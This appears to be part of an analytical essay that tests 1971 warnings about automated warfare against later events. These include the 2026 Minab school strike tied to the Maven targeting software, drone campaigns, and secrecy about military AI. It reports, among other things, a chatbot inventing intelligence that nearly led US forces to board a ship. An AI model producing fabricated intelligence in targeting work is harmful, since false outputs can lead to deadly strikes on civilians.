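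The talks broke down just before 5 a.m. on 21 November, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Delegates settled for a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding. The mandate's wording is close to that of 2021. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that discussions will continue until 2028. UN secretary-general António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

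The UN General Assembly votes by majority, so no single country can block a resolution there. According to the campaign, 156 states backed an Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2025, but such resolutions do not bind states as a treaty would. Supporters could also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as governments did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Russia could not veto that treaty, but it would not have to join it.

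## Which warnings held up

The seven warnings come from a satirical essay by Paul Dickson and John Rothchild, who did not number them or put dates on them. Anyone who draws up such a list today already knows which subjects turned out to matter. Vague warnings are also easy to confirm. In fifty years of air strikes, some were bound to kill the wrong people, however the attackers found their targets. Each warning therefore needs a test that it could fail, which usually means checking the reason the writers gave as well as the outcome they feared.

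### Mistaken targets

The warning that sensors cannot tell soldiers from civilians comes true if attackers who have little to go on but a remote view of people's behaviour kill civilians by mistake. Signature strikes carry this risk because they target unidentified people based on their behaviour. Derek Gregory wrote in openDemocracy's *The American way of bombing?* that the CIA had authority to make such strikes from 2008, and he linked their name to the "target signatures" of the Vietnam War. The number of civilians they killed is hard to establish because the CIA did not know who its targets were when it fired.

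A strike in Kabul in August 2021 is better documented, though the US military, not the CIA, carried it out. A drone crew watched a car for hours before firing. The military later admitted that it had hit the wrong vehicle and killed ten civilians. Ekbia cites the case in *Killing in the Name of Precision*, an essay on the origins of drone warfare.

The warning has held up, although the difficulty has moved from seeing people to working out who they are. The case against it is that sensors have improved enormously. Igloo White used microphones and tremor detectors, and one pilot who flew reconnaissance over South Vietnam said he could not see people from a thousand feet. By 2011, according to Gregory, the Air Force was claiming that its new camera systems could watch 100 square kilometres at once without losing detail. But the crew in Kabul could see the car clearly and still misjudged who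 was in it.

### Errors and the school at Minab

Dickson and Rothchild also feared that a programming error or a faulty sensor would kill the wrong people. It is unclear whether the deadliest recent case attributed to military AI fits this warning, because the failure may have been only in the information people gave the machine or the way they used it, not in the machine itself.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern town of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, put the death toll at 156, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed, according to KEYT. American planners had used the Maven Smart System to draw up their targets. This Palantir software combines intelligence from many sources and recommends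 what to strike.

The data were wrong long before Maven used them. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarised a Bloomberg investigation that found US databases still listed the compound as a military site. Satellite images suggest that walls had separated the school from the neighbouring base by 2017, and a picture from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

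An analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a tool that was not connected to the targeting database. Staff reviewed the site several more times without correcting the entry. Both details come from press reports that 25 senators cited in a letter of 13 July (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026).

People then missed chances to catch the mistake. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development system had carried repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that personnel ignored the warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Central Command, which ran the campaign, had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one. Nobody from that team or its counterparts elsewhere in the Pentagon reviewed the site before the launch.

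Maven's role is harder to judge. Planners entered the site along with other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Officials told Bloomberg that some users had trusted Maven to flag outdated records or contradictions, though it is unclear why. Palantir responded that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

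Palantir has since added features that look for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. This suggests that software could have made a check that some users wrongly assumed it was already making, though it does not prove that the earlier version malfunctioned. If CNN's sources are right, personnel had received other warnings that the data were old, so the missing feature matters less.

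In March, officials had told The New York Times (2026) that the error was probably an ordinary human one and unlikely to have come from new technology. The later reports of over-reliance on AI are compatible with that, because relying too much on a tool is also a human error. The software let planners do in minutes the work on target lists that had once taken hours, and the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often starts with unchallenged false assumptions. AI that copies existing practice, Lewis said, "can speed up that type of error".

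Most of this comes from anonymous officials. Central Command received the Pentagon's findings in April, but the Pentagon had not published them by 26 November. In October it was planning to withhold them until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). The full report could still show that Maven malfunctioned.

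Torpey also describes a clearer machine error that did far less harm. A special operations analyst's chatbot made up a claim that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran, and US forces nearly boarded the ship. This is close to what Dickson and Rothchild imagined, except that nobody died. These cases partly bear out their warning about machine error, but none involved a surrender, so their white-flag example remains untested.

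### Responsibility

Dickson and Rothchild thought nobody would be held responsible for a massacre carried out by machines because nobody could reconstruct what had happened. The warning holds up only if machines have made an attack impossible to trace.

Investigators have traced the Minab strike in detail. On 8 March, eight days after the strike, the research group Bellingcat said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk hitting next to the school, ProPublica reported. By the summer, officials had told reporters which note went astray, in what year, and in what kind of system. Computer records made the chain of mistakes easier to reconstruct than the writers expected.

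In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission said the failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had already argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

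But the US government had not publicly accepted responsibility when Torpey wrote in September. President Trump first blamed Iran and later said he didn't think anyone would "ever be able to say what happened there". After the Kabul strike, the Pentagon admitted the mistake but disciplined no one.

Automation probably does not explain this. In the My Lai massacre, which Dickson and Rothchild used as their comparison, soldiers shot people at close range, and a court convicted only one soldier, Lieutenant William Calley. Dickson and Rothchild were right that people might escape punishment for such killings but wrong about why, so this warning partly held up. At Minab, the government's refusal to publish what it knew has been a bigger obstacle than any gap in the evidence.

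### Political cost

The claim that a war watched from afar no longer hurts leaders politically combines two claims. One is that leaders will use force more readily if their own soldiers are safe. The other is that voters will not punish them for it.

The American drone campaigns of the Obama years support both warnings to some extent. Ekbia argues that drones appealed to the administration because they let it fight insurgents without putting "American lives" in danger. Gregory describes the result as a less visible and less public war. Ekbia also notes that American drones flew almost 20,000 hours in 1999 and 200,000 in 2009. This growth is weak evidence that drones lower the threshold for using force, because most of it came before Obama took office, while the United States was already fighting in Afghanistan and Iraq with ground troops.

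None of this separates the effect of drones from everything else that changed. A better test would be to describe the same mission to three groups of people, as carried out by drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops, and compare how many in each group supported it. This would still measure the public's attitude rather than a president's.

The Iran war counts against the second claim. The United States struck 13,000 targets in the first month, but O'Connor found no conclusive victory nearly nine months after the war began. Domestic support was falling sharply, and Trump and Vice President JD Vance acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to their party's losses in the November midterm elections.

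The war with Iran is an imperfect test because Iran could hit back. It was still striking American forces in the region, and the danger kept most oil tankers out of the Strait of Hormuz. Dickson and Rothchild had imagined a public that could follow the war as entertainment because the enemy could not harm them. Distance protects a government much less when the enemy can retaliate, even if only by disrupting oil supplies. The warning partly held up, since a distant war against a weak enemy can carry little political risk, but automated targeting alone does not ensure this.

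### Secrecy

In 1970 the electronic battlefield escaped congressional scrutiny in much the way Dickson and Rothchild described. Several dozen contractors shared the work, from IBM and General Electric to small specialists, and the two writers joked that the programme could have no cost overruns because it had no original estimate. They quoted the trade magazine *Product Engineering*, which predicted in February 1970 that members of Congress would find they had been "trapped again" into paying for a programme they knew almost nothing about.

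By the end of 1971, Senate hearings and government auditors had put figures on at least part of the concealed cost. The warning was accurate about how the spending had gone unnoticed, but it overstated how hard it would be for a determined investigator to add up costs scattered across the budget.

In 2026 the better-documented secrecy is about how the military uses AI. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter what part Maven and other AI tools had played in identifying the Minab school. The Pentagon had still not answered publicly when Torpey wrote in September, citing its investigation. The 25 senators asked in July for the complete report and an unclassified version within a week, but the report was still unpublished four months later.

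Some information came out incidentally in a lawsuit. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that in June the government told a federal court it had used Grok, the AI model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to enable strikes on Iran. The government was defending Musk's data centre in the case. To oversee a weapon, legislators need to know how it performs as well as what it costs.

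The warning that the Pentagon hid spending from Congress by scattering it across budgets held up for 1970. These episodes support a wider worry about oversight today, because a legislator could know exactly what Maven cost and still not know what it recommended at Minab. They do not show that the Pentagon hides its AI spending from Congress.

### Spread

Dickson and Rothchild expected the technology to reach borders, homes and other countries, and part of this had already happened when they wrote. Salt spray kept setting off sensors in the grounds of President Nixon's house at Key Biscayne, Florida, and a school for sensor operators had existed in South Vietnam since late 1969. A fair test of their prediction is therefore whether the technology spread much further than these early examples.

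The warning that battlefield sensors would be used domestically clearly held up on the border, where the Border Patrol still uses ground sensors and now has camera towers and drones as well. The evidence for homes is thinner, since the example given was a president's lawn and not an ordinary household.

Drones have spread far more widely. Ekbia, whose latest sources date from November 2022, cites reports that more than seventy countries had developed some drone capacity, and notes that governments use drones for policing as well as war. The count includes drones that carry only cameras, so it doesn't show how many countries can carry out drone strikes.

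Dickson and Rothchild's warning about spread is the most clearly borne out of the seven. It was not an obvious prediction at the time. In 1973 an antiwar group, New England Action Research, wrote in Science for the People's *Toys Against the People (Or Remote Warfare)* that the United States military alone would effectively control the advanced electronic battlefield. The recipients Dickson and Rothchild named, South Vietnam and South Korea, were American allies getting American equipment. They did not foresee Iran supplying attack drones to Russia.

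### Artificial intelligence

Dickson and Rothchild based their warning that military money for artificial intelligence would lead to weapons on little more than the Pentagon's funding of two laboratory robots, though their essay contained better evidence. ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was also working on Nite Gazelle, an unmanned attack helicopter with a device for detecting moving targets, and had put almost $30 million into the electronic battlefield in 1970.

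AI is now part of the process that leads to air strikes, but sources disagree on how large its part is, which matters for deciding who chose a target. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reported that Claude, Anthropic's language model, was embedded in Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. The New York Times wrote that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

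Military Times reported that Aero Center, a Ukrainian company, builds semi-autonomous drones and deploys them at the front against Russia. A person still chooses the target for a semi-autonomous weapon, so neither these drones nor Maven is evidence that armies have handed the whole decision to a machine.

The warning partly held up. AI did come to be used in targeting, but Claude and Grok are commercial products that private companies developed for general use and the military adopted later. Dickson and Rothchild did not consider that companies might build the more capable machines for other customers and then sell them to the Pentagon. The argument based on who paid for the research would therefore not have covered much of this use.

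### What Dickson and Rothchild missed

The 1971 essay's only passage about a war in which both sides have automated weapons is a joke. The two sides mark out an area and let their machines fight until one side has "fewer blasted components". The writers called this a happy alternative to war, then turned to what worried them, "American electronics vs. guerrilla flesh".

Both sides in Ukraine have the electronics, and people still die in large numbers. Drones have caused a large share of the casualties in both armies, and Russia has used Iranian-made ones to damage infrastructure in Ukrainian cities. Soldiers still fight alongside these machines. This undermines Westmoreland's hope, which Dickson mocked but did not really dispute, that machines could replace men.

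The writers also got cost wrong. They described a system that cost billions of dollars, but Ekbia lists American military drones at prices from $180 million down to $6,000. A weaker side can afford to lose many of the cheapest ones. Surveillance and remote attack are no longer limited to the richer army, and an army that relies on them must now expect to face them too.

Dickson knew about accurate weapons, because his 1976 book covered laser guidance, but the danger described in the essay is mostly imprecision. Guided weapons have reduced that danger, but they don't prevent strikes on wrongly chosen targets. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of Aero Center, had no inside knowledge of the Minab strike but told Military Times that it had almost certainly hit the coordinates the military supplied. Later reports that the school itself was on the target list suggest that he was right and that greater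 accuracy would not have saved anyone in the building.
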